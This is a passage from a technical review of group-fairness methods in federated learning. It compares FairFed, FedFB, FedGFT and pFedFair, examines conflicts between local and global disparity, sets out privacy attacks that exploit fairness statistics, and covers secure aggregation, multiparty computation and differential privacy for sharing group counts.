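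At the start of each round, the clients calculate $F_k$ for the current model. The server averages these figures and sends back a single number $C$, which has the sign of the global gap and, if $J$ is the square, twice its size. Each client then minimises

$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda\, C\, F_k(\theta)$$

In the example, $C$ is −0.96. Both branches can lower their objective by giving women higher scores or men lower ones, so they now work to reduce a disparity that neither has in its own data. Training uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions because the gradient requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

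This also works at clients that hold only one group. A client with only women cannot compare them with another group, but it can use the number from the server to see whether women are behind overall and adjust their scores. Local reweighing has no effect there, and FairFed can only change the client's influence.

### What each client discloses

All of these methods keep individual records at the client, and the server needs only totals. The methods differ in how many totals the server needs and how often it needs them.

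| Method | What a client calculates about groups | How often | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reweighing | Four counts of group and label | Once | The four totals |
| FairFed | Its contribution to the global gap, and its distance from that gap | Every round, plus counts at the start | The global gap and the average distance |
| FedFB | Its contribution for each group, based on the model's errors | Every round or every few rounds, plus counts at the start | The total for each group |
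| FedGFT | Its contribution to the global gap | Every round, plus counts at the start | The global gap |

Ezzeldin and colleagues object that FedFB requires clients to share the model's performance on each group explicitly, but Zeng and colleagues specify secure aggregation for these figures. The objection is correct only if FedFB runs without that protection, and without it FairFed would also expose its clients' figures. Zeng and colleagues also offer a version that rounds each figure to a few bits, which limits how much it can reveal but makes the weights less exact.

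The contributions need protection even though each is a single number. In FedGFT, a phone with one user would send a positive number if that user belonged to the disadvantaged group and a negative number otherwise.

### Results on the same data

Ezzeldin and colleagues ran three of the four methods on their uneven divisions of Adult and COMPAS. The table shows the equal opportunity difference and accuracy at the most uneven setting.

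| Method | Adult: difference | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: difference | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no correction | −0.174 | 0.835 | −0.065 | 0.674 |
| Global reweighing | −0.030 | 0.834 | −0.060 | 0.673 |
| FedFB | −0.019 | 0.825 | −0.062 | 0.674 |
| FairFed with local reweighing | −0.017 | 0.830 | −0.057 | 0.672 |

Coordination clearly helped on Adult, where all three coordinated methods at least halved the difference of −0.065 left by local reweighing alone. The 0.002 gap between FairFed and FedFB is too small to be meaningful, especially since the researchers chose each method's settings by the final equal opportunity difference. Global reweighing, the simplest method, came close to both with almost no loss of accuracy.

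When the Adult clients were nearly identical, coordination added little. The difference was +0.014 with local reweighing, +0.013 with FairFed plus local reweighing, and +0.010 with global reweighing. On COMPAS, none of the methods in the table reduced the difference much in the uneven setting. Combining FairFed with the feature transformation changed the difference there from −0.065 to +0.037, so the group that had the lower true positive rate now had the higher one.

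Closing the gap in true positive rates also left much of the gap in positive prediction rates. When the Adult dataset was split unevenly across clients, this second gap, the statistical parity difference, was −0.116 with FairFed and local reweighing, compared with −0.176 for FedAvg.

The gains on naturally divided data were less convincing. With census records divided by state, FairFed narrowed the equal opportunity difference by race from −0.062 to −0.050, with almost no change in accuracy (0.800 to 0.799). Local reweighing had widened the difference slightly, to −0.066, so coordination did help, but about four fifths of the original disparity remained.

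For the hospital staff, FairFed reduced the difference between men and women from −0.199 to 0.004, while accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.556. A model that always gave the same answer would be right about 53% of the time and have no gap at all, so the corrected model's fairness has little practical value. Ezzeldin and colleagues did not report results for FedFB or global reweighing on either of these datasets.

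Wang and colleagues also tested FairFed, with much worse results. They divided Adult among ten clients, used race as the sensitive attribute and spread both groups and labels unevenly. Over 20 runs at their most uneven setting, the average equal opportunity gap was 5.2 percentage points with FedAvg, 5.2 with local reweighing, 1.8 with FairFed and 0.9 with FedGFT. Accuracy was about 80% for every method except FairFed, which averaged 67.9% with a reported standard error of 19 points. A spread that wide suggests training failed completely in some runs. They tried values of $\beta$ up to 10, which can make the weights swing wildly and may be the cause.

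FedGFT had the smallest gap in nearly all the paper's tests. But on celebrity photographs, it reduced the statistical parity gap only from 14.7 to 8.1 points at the most uneven setting, and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.9%. In each of these three papers, the proposed method generally performed best. Because the papers used different attributes, divisions and measures, their results are stronger evidence for coordination in general than for any one method.

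### When a global correction opens local gaps

In the two-branch bank, men and women originally had the same approval rate within each branch. Global reweighing changes this:

| Weighted approval rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 58% | 92% |
| Branch B | 8% | 42% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The weights eliminate the 48-point gap across the bank and create a gap of about 34 points in favour of women at each branch. A model that learned these rates would pass a global audit, but a man at branch A could reasonably complain that women applying to the same branch do much better.

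Hamman and Dutta decompose global disparity into a unique and a redundant part, and local disparity into the same unique part and a masked part. The bank began with 0.17 bits of global disparity, all of it redundant. In the reweighed data, global disparity is zero, so the unique and redundant parts are zero too. Local disparity has risen from zero to about 0.06 bits, all of it masked, because the gaps at the two branches cancel out only when added together.

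Because none of the three parts can be negative, removing all local disparity leaves only the redundant part, so local correction achieves global fairness only if that part is zero. It is zero if every client has the same proportions of men and women. Similarly, removing all global disparity leaves only the masked part. Correcting unique disparity reduces both local and global disparity. Unique disparity occurs, for example, when every client has the same mix of groups and the model favours men everywhere.

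A bank can satisfy both requirements at once, but it may have to make many wrong decisions to do so. Suppose that 80% of the applicants at branch A and 20% at branch B would repay, with no difference between men and women at either branch, and that the bank can tell which applicants would repay. It can then approve men and women at equal rates within each branch without making any wrong decisions. To equalize the rates across the whole bank, it must make at least 48 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, for example by refusing 24 men who would repay and approving 24 women who would not. To do both, it must approve the same proportion of applicants at each branch, which requires at least 60 wrong decisions.

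Hamman and Dutta turned this kind of calculation into a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The solution gives the highest accuracy that any model could achieve within given limits on local and global disparity, based on the number of records for each combination of client, group and label. A federation could solve the problem before training to learn whether its fairness targets would allow enough accuracy. But clients would have to disclose more than for global reweighing, because the calculation needs each client's counts separately.

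They also trained FedAvg models on Adult with sex as the attribute. When both clients had about the same share of women as the whole dataset, roughly a third, most of the disparity was unique. As the clients' shares diverged, the unique component shrank and the other two components grew. Local and global fairness are therefore most likely to conflict when group shares differ across clients, which is also when coordination is most needed.

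### A separate model for each client

If the goal is local fairness, the clients do not all have to use the same model. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows why a single model can be wasteful even if the same features predict the same outcome everywhere. At a branch where most applicants are men, giving the few women the men's approval rate equalises the rates while changing the fewest decisions. Where most applicants are women, changing the men's rate alters fewer decisions. A shared model applies one solution to every branch, and in the paper's experiments it moved toward the rate of the group that was larger overall.

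Their method trains a shared model $w$ and a personal model $w_i$ for each of the $m$ clients:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\{L_i(w) + \lambda \min_{w_i}\left[L_i^{\text{fair}}(w_i) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_i - w\rVert^2\right]\right\}$$

$L_i$ is the ordinary prediction error, and $L_i^{\text{fair}}$ adds a penalty for the gap between groups on that client's own data. The last term keeps the personal model close to the shared one, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps it closer. The client makes decisions with its personal model, which draws on what other clients have learned about predicting the outcome but applies the client's own correction. The client sends no group statistics, but its updates depend partly on the penalty.

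Lei and colleagues divided the Adult dataset among five clients. The sex that was in the minority across the federation was in the majority at client 1. Their measure adds the gap in favourable predictions to the gap in unfavourable ones. The two gaps are equal, so the measure is twice the usual statistical parity gap.

| Method | Client 1: accuracy | Client 1: gap | Other clients: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
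| FedAvg, no correction | 85.1% | 0.188 | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Penalty, each client alone | 81.9% | 0.037 | 0.020 to 0.038 |
| Penalty with FedAvg | 81.9% | 0.104 | 0.058 to 0.073 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 0.031 | 0.012 to 0.035 |

With one shared model, the penalty worked worst for the unusual client, which would have had a smaller gap at the same accuracy if it had trained alone. pFedFair gave it the smallest gap and lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The results were similar on COMPAS, where client 1 had a gap of 0.155 with the shared model and 0.051 with pFedFair.

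Personal models do not solve the problem of the two-branch bank. Its branches have no local gaps, so pFedFair would leave the overall difference of 48 points unchanged. Hamman and Dutta note that their results also cover personalised models, so redundant disparity remains there too. With personal models, two applicants with identical records may also get different answers from different branches. Hospitals might accept that more easily than a bank that has to explain its decisions to a regulator.

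### Clients with different fairness problems

The methods so far assume that every client wants to correct the same gap. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) examined what happens when clients want to correct different gaps. They took census data from 20 states or territories and removed records so that ten clients had a large gap by sex and the other ten by marital status. The models did not receive sex, marital status or race as inputs. The researchers compared clients training alone with three federated corrections: reweighing, a penalty method called PUFFLE, and FedMinMax, which improves predictions for the group with the worst ones.

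In such a federation, a client may contribute data and computing time without getting a better or fairer model for its own population. Whether it gains depends partly on the size of its initial gap. Corbucci and colleagues build on Chang and Shokri's finding that clients with large gaps tend to benefit from FedAvg, while those with small gaps tend to lose. To help a client, a correction must also address the attribute on which that client has a gap. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, reweighing by sex left the racial gap practically unchanged.

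Corbucci and colleagues conclude that a federation should match its objectives to its clients' needs. They also tested grouping clients by the attribute whose disparity they want to correct and training each group separately. This gives every client a relevant correction, but each group has less data, and each client has to reveal which disparity concerns it most.

Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) built a set of benchmarks for this problem in *FeDa4Fair*. They use "illusion of fairness" to describe a model that looks fair on average at the server but remains unfair at individual clients. The twelve datasets are derived from American and Dutch census records and photographs of celebrities. In half of them, clients have gaps for different attributes, such as sex at one client and race at another. In the other half, the gaps are for different values of the same attribute. For example,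 one client has its largest gap for Black people and another for Asian people. Both kinds come in cross-silo and cross-device versions.

In the cross-silo census benchmark for different attributes, Heilmann and colleagues removed records until every client had a gap above 0.09. The gap by sex was larger at 22 of the 51 clients and the gap by race at 29. They then compared locally trained models with models trained using plain FedAvg, reweighing and PUFFLE. Both corrections targeted sex only, and PUFFLE was set to keep the shared model's gap to at most 0.05, with no guarantee for any single client. They conclude that one-size-fits-all corrections are inadequate when clients have different biases. Reporting only the shared model's gap by sex would not reveal this problem.

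Gaps measured client by client are unreliable when groups are small. When Heilmann and colleagues divided Wyoming's census records into five clients, the gap by sex in the labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.27 across clients, but the largest gap by race ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. Wyoming has only about 3,000 records, so a gap of 1.00 may come from a group of one or two people. *FedFACT* (2025) reports both the global gap and the largest gap at any client, which is better than reporting either alone. Its experiments used only two clients for COMPAS and five for each of the other datasets, so that there were enough records for the local figures.

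### The objection to simulated clients

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi argue in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) that research on fairness in federated learning has defined its problem too narrowly. Papers on group fairness often cite hospitals, banks and courts as their motivation, but evaluate a method by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients. Fewer than 10% of the papers they examined used data from the application domain. In their view, treating clients as equally resourced, equally motivated and equally affected hides some of the inequalities that fairness methods are supposed to address. A gap of 0.02 on such data is weak evidence of whom a real system would harm, or how badly.

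Salazar and colleagues found that 33 of 48 works on group fairness in federated learning used Adult, a dataset from a 1994 census survey. Of the results in this section, only those for the states and the hospital staff come from data that divides naturally into clients. FairFed removed only about a fifth of the disparity in the state data, and the model trained on the hospital staff data was hardly better than guessing.

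Heilmann and colleagues accept much of the criticism and present their benchmarks as a response to it. They defend simulation by arguing that real federated datasets with conflicting biases are extremely rare, and that researchers should find out how a method fails before anyone uses it on real people. Simulation is justified for this purpose, since no hospital will deliberately create a disparity to test whether a method can remove it. But this answers only part of the objection. The new benchmarks represent clients with different problems more realistically, yet the researchers still decided how large those problems would be, and predicting incomes from census data harms nobody. Only a study of a working federation could establish whether a smaller gap would mean fairer loans or earlier diagnoses.

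## Judging what shared statistics and updates reveal

Suppose a bank branch has records of only one woman who repaid her loan, and it reports its true positive rate for women after every round of training. That rate is the share of such women whom the model would approve. With one woman, it is either 0 or 1, so it reveals the model's prediction for her. Because the server also holds the model, it can use the rate to narrow down her income, savings and other features. If the rate is 1, they must form a combination that the model approves. Each later round has a slightly different model and can rule out more combinations.

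A larger group gives better protection, but a rate of exactly 0 or 1 still discloses the prediction for everyone in it.

Successive totals can expose one person even when each total covers many people. The two-branch bank counted 26 approved women among its 200 applicants. If the only change over the next month is one new applicant, and the count rises to 27, anyone who knows who that applicant is learns that she is a woman and was approved. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it still reveals the totals. Totals of the model's predictions are harder to exploit this way, because the predictions for other people may also have changed between counts.

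If a secure total comes from only two clients, each can also subtract its own number to get the other's. With ten clients, nine would have to pool their numbers to work out the tenth client's number.

### Who can look, and what they see

Privacy research usually assumes that participants are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to infer what they can from the data they receive. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, add that some clients, and even the server, may pool their knowledge.

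| Observer | In ordinary federated learning | Possible additions from attribute-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update and record count | Group counts, rates or gaps, and the clients' new weights |
| Another client | The averaged model in every round | The global gap, or weights for each group and label |
| User of the finished model | Predictions, often with a confidence score | A published gap, or a statement that the model meets a fairness standard |

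Secure aggregation would let the server see only totals. A client that only reweights its own records sends nothing extra, but its update still reflects the heavier weight given to some people's records.

Observers can use shared statistics and updates for membership inference or attribute inference. Membership alone can be sensitive. In COMPAS, for example, it reveals that someone was a criminal defendant. A simple membership attack relies on models usually making smaller errors on their training records than on new ones. The attacker calculates the model's error for a known person and guesses "member" if the error is below a threshold. If half the people tested are members, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

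### What a fairness figure gives away

A stronger membership attack uses imitations of the target model, called shadow models. The attacker knows which records trained the shadow models, so they can train a classifier to recognise the signs of membership. Bendoukha and colleagues made the shadow models more faithful by using the target's group gap. They trained a generator of synthetic records against two opponents, one trained to distinguish synthetic records from real ones and the other trained to tell the groups apart. Giving the second opponent more weight makes the synthetic records less biased. The attacker adjusts this weight until models trained on the records have about the same gap as the target.

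The researchers built generators for Adult and COMPAS and reported the attack's accuracy against a model trained on Adult. Matching a single group statistic, the target's equal opportunity difference, raised the accuracy from a useless 0.50 to 0.63. The paper calls this a gain of around 19% or 20%, but it is 13 percentage points, or 26% of the starting figure. An attacker who already had real records resembling the training data, as the standard shadow-model attack assumes, might gain less from the statistic.

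A client's weight in the average also affects how exposed its records are. In a test with two clients weighted 0.9 and 0.1, Bendoukha and colleagues found that the shared model's confidence was strongly related to membership in the first client's data. Its confidence on the second client's records was almost the same as on records outside the training data. A method such as FairFed, which increases some clients' weights, may therefore also make the people in those clients' records more exposed. A server that could read the weights would know which client to attack. Ezzeldin and colleagues hide the weights with secure aggregation, and Bendoukha and colleagues propose encrypting the gaps that determine them.

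In the attack from *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022), the attacker needs to know that a model meets a fairness constraint, but not the exact gap. The attacker also knows the features and labels of everyone in the training data and wants to recover their sensitive attribute, which is not a model input. The attacker trains a classifier to guess that attribute, using a separate set of similar people whose attribute is known.

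The attacker then checks the guesses against the constraint. Suppose the model approves 50 of 100 people, and the attacker has guessed that 50 are women, 15 of them approved, and 50 are men, 35 of them approved. If the attacker knows that the model satisfies statistical parity, at least 20 of these guesses have to change to give both groups an approval rate of 50%. The attacker changes the least confident ones, for example by relabelling some approved "men" as women.

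Ferry and colleagues tested this on Adult and on two sets of census records from Texas. The table shows the share of people whose attribute the attacker guessed correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data and attribute | Constraint | Before using the constraint | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Statistical parity | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Adult, sex | Equal opportunity | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Income, race | Statistical parity | 71.5% | 76.4% |
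| Income, race | Equal opportunity | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Public health insurance, age | Statistical parity | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Public health insurance, age | Equal opportunity | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Most of the attacker's success came from proxies, which would have been available without any fairness correction. The fairness constraint raised the attacker's success by up to about six percentage points, with larger increases when the constraint was tighter. Equal opportunity added little because it applies only to people with a favourable label, who were a minority in these datasets.

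Keeping the constraint secret hardly helped when it was statistical parity. The attacker can measure the model's gaps on the separate set of people and assume that the developer targeted the smallest one. On Adult, this identified statistical parity in 95% of runs, and the final accuracy was 85.6%, almost the same as when the attacker knew the constraint.

Ferry and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which a developer without the sensitive attribute sent a series of models to a third party that held it. The developer learned only whether each model was fair. Each answer ruled out some ways of dividing the people into groups, and with enough answers the developer could reconstruct the attribute. An organisation might well choose this arrangement to protect privacy, since the attribute never leaves the third party.

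### What the corrected model remembers

A correction can also change how much the model itself reveals, even if nobody publishes a fairness figure. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) used pooled data to compare ordinary decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, with trees trained under a limit on the equalised odds gap. Their attack set a separate error threshold for each combination of group and label.

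The largest increase, found in records of law students with race as the sensitive attribute, was for white students with the unfavourable label. This group made up 2.7% of the data, and the ordinary model performed worst on it.

| Limit on the gap | Accuracy on their training records | Accuracy on their new records | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 10.8% | 0.711 |
| 0.1 | 49.7% | 10.9% | 0.777 |
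| 0.001 | 54.3% | 11.8% | 0.818 |

The constraint required better results for this small subgroup on the training data, and the model achieved them largely by memorising individual students. It hardly improved at classifying new ones. For white students with the favourable label, who made up 81.5% of the data, attack accuracy rose only from 0.510 to 0.515.

The effect was larger with deeper trees. Attack accuracy for the worst-served students rose from 0.561 to 0.583 with trees limited to five levels of questions, and from 0.874 to 0.955 with fifteen levels. The increases were smaller on the other datasets. In COMPAS, with race as the attribute, attack accuracy for the worst-served subgroup rose from 0.611 to 0.648. With sex as the attribute, the risk fell slightly for one subgroup.

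These figures are close to a worst case, because Chang and Shokri chose the thresholds knowing who was in the training data. Their corrected models also fitted the training data better overall (97.5% against 95.9% for the law students), so some of the extra risk may come from closer fitting rather than from the fairness constraint itself.

Correcting predictions after training had the opposite effect. On synthetic data, it lowered attack accuracy for the worst-served subgroup from 0.639 to 0.55. But it achieved equality by making the model worse for another subgroup, whose training accuracy fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

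Results for neural networks trained on photographs are more encouraging. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained models to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, with nine times as many pictures of one sex as of the other. Blending training examples from the two groups reduced the gap between them and also weakened standard attacks. The attacks weakened because the model became less confident about most of its training pictures, which made its outputs for them more like its outputs for new pictures.

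| Attack using predictions only | Uncorrected model | Corrected model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Attribute inference (sex) | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |

The last column covers an attacker who can query both the uncorrected and corrected models. The correction changes men's and women's scores differently, so comparing a person's two scores reveals their sex far more often than either score alone. For membership inference, the comparison did little more than restore the risk that the correction had removed. The benefit for attribute inference varied between datasets. On another collection of faces, access to both models raised accuracy only from 49.6% to 53.4%.

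Tian and colleagues imagine an attacker who records an online service's predictions over time, or who reports the service's bias so that the owner has to correct it. An attacker has more opportunity in a federation because clients receive the model in every round. If the correction starts partway through training, any client that saved an earlier copy has the model from both before and after the correction.

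The two sets of results could both be correct, because Chang and Shokri measured each subgroup separately, whereas Tian and colleagues reported averages, which can fall while the risk for a small subgroup rises. The models and corrections also differed. According to Bendoukha and colleagues, Kulynych and colleagues found that fairness corrections could even out different groups' vulnerability to membership attacks.

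In a broader comparison, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five corrections on six real datasets and a synthetic one. Their results support the view that corrections do not all change membership risk in the same direction. Reweighing modestly reduced the risk for decision trees and neural networks. A constraint method of the kind Chang and Shokri used gave the largest reductions for random forests, which combine many trees, but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Under every correction, the smallest subgroups tended to remain the most exposed.

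A simplified calculation shows why group size matters. If the model learns about a group mainly from that group's own records, one record among $n$ supplies about $1/n$ of what it learns. Removing one person takes away 5% of this information in a subgroup of 20 and 0.05% in a subgroup of 2,000. The effect on the predictions shrinks roughly in the same proportion, so membership is harder to detect in the larger group.

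All three of these studies used pooled data. By the same reasoning, the privacy risk in a federation should be greater from someone who can read a single client's update than from someone who has only the finished model, because the update depends on fewer people from each group. If a hospital has six patients from a minority group, the six thousand in the whole federation help protect them only if secure aggregation hides the hospital's update.

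### Hiding the attribute inside the model

*RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025) presents a federated method meant to improve both privacy and fairness with the same change. As in the adversarial method that Minatel and colleagues tested, each client trains its model to make it harder for a second network to predict the sensitive attribute, here skin tone. The second network bases its predictions on the model's internal calculations. If those calculations contain little information about skin tone, an attacker has less to extract, and the model has less basis for treating people differently.

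The server also reweights the clients using a score $u$ that each one sends, which measures how unevenly the model's uncertainty is spread across skin tones. A client's weight is proportional to $e^{-2u}$, so a client with a score of 0.1 counts about 2.2 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

The main test was detecting people in 32,000 photographs divided evenly among four similar clients, with ten levels of skin tone.

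| Method | Detection accuracy | Distance from equal favourable rates | Membership attack success | Attribute attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.638 | 0.216 | 0.334 | 0.443 |
| FairFed | 0.701 | 0.250 | 0.441 | 0.526 |
| RESFL | 0.665 | 0.229 | 0.209 | 0.183 |

The third column shows how far the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes is from 1. RESFL did slightly worse than FedAvg on this measure, but it reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.236 to 0.196. RESFL improved privacy much more clearly than it improved fairness. Both attacks were more successful against FairFed than against FedAvg, which fits the concern about correction by client weights. The success rates are not on the same scale as the attack accuracies in the other studies, where guessing scores 0.5.

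With RESFL, fairness and privacy improved together only when the pressure to hide skin tone was mild. At ten times that pressure, membership attack success fell further, to 0.136, but the equal opportunity gap grew to 0.314, larger than with FedAvg. Parikh and colleagues found a similar conflict in tables of personal data. RESFL gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and its clients still send the server a fairness score in every round without secure aggregation, which Wasif and colleagues plan to add.

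### A test for a team's own system

These results vary too much for a team to infer its own risk from them. It can instead attack its own system before deployment:

1. **List the outputs.** For every figure that leaves a client, note who receives it and how often. Find the smallest number of people behind it at any client, and the smallest change between two releases. A rate based on one woman, or an exact total that can grow by one identifiable newcomer, fails without further testing.
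2. **Train two versions.** Use the same clients, records and type of model, once with the correction and once without it. Keep some similar records out of training to serve as non-members.
3. **Attack each subgroup.** Run membership attacks on both versions for every combination of group and label. Use several attacks, since *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that different attacks can expose different training records.
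4. **Give the attacker realistic knowledge.** Include any published gap and earlier versions of the model. For the server, include the updates it can read, and for clients, the models from every round and the numbers they could pool.
5. **Test attribute inference against proxies.** First guess the attribute from the other features alone, then add what the federation reveals. Only the improvement counts as a leak from the federation.

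The team should base its decision on the change for the most exposed subgroup rather than the average change. Suleymanov and colleagues sensibly repeated their tests 20 times, because results for small subgroups are erratic. With 20 members and 20 non-members, random guessing reaches an accuracy of 0.65 or more about once in 25 attempts. The team should also choose the attack's thresholds on separate records, since picking the best threshold for the same 40 people can make a model appear to leak information when it does not.

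If the correction raises the risk for a subgroup, the team can try a simpler model or a looser constraint, publish fewer figures, or merge very small groups in its reports, but merging may hide the disparity that the team wanted to measure. The team should repeat the test whenever a client joins or leaves, since a different group may then be the smallest.

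## Computing group statistics without exposing them

Global reweighing needs only four totals, one for each combination of group and label, so nobody has to know how many of the approved women applied at a particular branch. Cryptography can compute the totals while hiding each client's share. However, the totals can still reveal information about individuals, and preventing this requires adding noise. Hiding each client's share also makes false reports harder to notice.

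### Splitting a count into shares

Suppose a bank's branches A, B and C have 8, 18 and 5 approved women, and two separate organisations each run a server for the bank. All arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. Branch A picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 417, and sends it to server 1. It sends 591 to server 2, because 417 + 591 = 1,008, which becomes 8 when only the last three digits are kept. The other branches split their counts the same way.

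| | Approved women | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 8 | 417 | 591 |
| Branch B | 18 | 655 | 363 |
| Branch C | 5 | 902 | 103 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 31 | 974 | 57 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The two sums, 974 and 57, add up to 1,031, and dropping the thousands digit gives the total, 31. Server 2 cannot infer anything about branch A's count from the number 591, because it was equally likely to receive 591 whatever the count was. If branch A had 300 approved women and had drawn 709 instead of 417, server 2 would still have received 591. The servers could work out a branch's count only by combining their shares.

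The branches repeat this for refused women, approved men and refused men. Real systems use a limit far larger than 1,000, so that no total can reach it and start again from zero.

### Masks, shares and encryption

Secure aggregation can produce the same total with one server. Each pair of branches agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one branch adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the masks are 300 for A and B, 150 for A and C, and 720 for B and C. Branch A sends 8 + 300 + 150 = 458. Branch B sends 18 − 300 + 720 = 438. Branch C gets 5 − 150 − 720 = −865, adds 1,000, and sends 135. The three numbers add up to 1,031. The masks cancel in this sum, so subtracting the 1,000 that C added gives the total, 31.

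If branch C loses its connection before sending its number, the masks it shared with the others no longer cancel. Practical protocols let the remaining clients help the server remove those masks. Lost connections are mainly a problem when the clients are phones.

Secure multiparty computation starts with shares, as in the table, but the servers can also multiply, divide and compare numbers that none of them can read. Addition has very little overhead because each server works alone, while multiplication and comparison require the servers to exchange messages.

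*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) applied this technique to fairness before most work on group fairness in federated learning. In its design, people split their sensitive attribute between a company and a regulator, so neither can read it. Together the two can train a model under a fairness constraint, certify that a model is fair, and check that a given decision came from the certified model. Later federated methods use the same idea, though this design was not federated because the company held everybody's other features in one place.

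Homomorphic encryption lets a single server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The branches send encrypted versions of 8, 18 and 5, and the server combines them into an encrypted 31. Whoever holds the whole key for decrypting this total could also decrypt each branch's count. The clients can prevent this by splitting the key among themselves so that, for example, at least six of ten must cooperate to decrypt anything.

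| | Who must not pool their knowledge | Main cost | Who sees the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with masks | The server and nearly all the clients | Agreeing on masks, and repairing the sum after dropouts | The server |
| Multiparty computation | The servers, or more than a permitted number of them | Separate organisations to run servers, and messages between them | Possibly nobody, if the servers publish only a later result |
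| Homomorphic encryption | Enough clients to decrypt | Slow calculations, large messages and joint decryption | The clients that decrypt it |

Masks are usually the natural choice for four counts collected once, especially if the federation already uses them to protect model updates. Multiparty computation is worth the extra effort when the servers have to do more than add. Homomorphic encryption suits a federation with a single server that should not see even the results.

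### Noise on counts

Differential privacy limits what a published total can reveal about one record. Adding or removing a record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. One record changes only one of the four counts, and only by 1, so adding Laplace noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ to each count is enough to meet this limit.

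The amount of noise in a total depends on who adds it. At ε = 1, adding noise once to the total gives an error with a standard deviation of 1.4. If 75 clients each add noise to their own count instead, some of it cancels out, but the standard deviation of the total is still √75 × 1.4 = 12.2. On a count of 100, that is an error of about 1% in the first case and 12% in the second.

The relative error from noise is largest for the smallest group, which is often the one the correction is supposed to help. If 75 clients each add separate noise, the total noise would typically be larger than a count of 10. Reweighing divides by these noisy counts, so a count close to zero produces a very large weight and a negative count produces a negative weight. Any implementation therefore needs a lower limit on the counts.

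When each client adds its own noise, clients do not have to trust anyone, because each noisy count reveals little about a single record even if the server reads it. Adding the noise only once requires a trusted party, or servers that generate it within a multiparty computation.

Clients can also generate the noise jointly. Each adds a random whole number, drawn from a distribution chosen so that the sum of these numbers follows a discrete Laplace distribution. With 75 clients and ε = 1, about 74 of them add zero to any given count. The noise leaves those clients' own contributions practically unprotected, so this method works only if secure aggregation hides everything except the sum. Clients that omit their noise, or reveal it to the server, weaken the protection for everyone.

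The guarantee also covers only a single record, and one person can contribute many. Someone who has rated 100 films contributes 100 records, each listing the same sex. Hiding that person's presence in the counts takes 100 times as much noise as hiding one rating.

### Noisy reweighing with eight clients

In Abay and colleagues' version of global reweighing, each client adds noise to its own counts and sends the noisy counts to the server without cryptographic protection. They tested the method on the Adult dataset with eight similar clients and sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

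| ε | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | Ratio of favourable rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 1.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 | 0.09 ± 0.16 | 1.84 ± 1.78 |
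| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 2.02 ± 1.62 |

Abay and colleagues concluded that the method works down to ε = 0.4, below which the F1 score dropped sharply. The table supports this only loosely, because the equal opportunity difference was worse at 0.4 than at 0.2, where there is twice as much noise.

A rough calculation suggests that the differences between runs at ε = 0.4 more likely come from the training itself than from the noise on the counts, and three runs are too few to average them out. The smallest of the four counts, women with a high income, was about 1,400 across the eight clients. At ε = 0.4, the clients' standard Laplace noise has a combined standard deviation of 10, or 0.7% of that count, which barely changes a weight. At ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is 400, more than a quarter of the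 count, and noise is a plausible cause of the poor result.

For organisations with thousands of records each, adding separate noise to the counts does little harm at ordinary values of ε. This does not carry over to phones, where a small total is split among many clients. The table also has no row for training without reweighing, so it shows how stable the correction was but not how much it helped.

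### PrivFairFL

The 2022 paper *PrivFairFL* addresses federated training on phones. Its published version, *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025), combines multiparty computation with differential privacy so that clients never disclose their sensitive attribute. It offers one correction before training, another after it, and a way to measure the gaps between groups.

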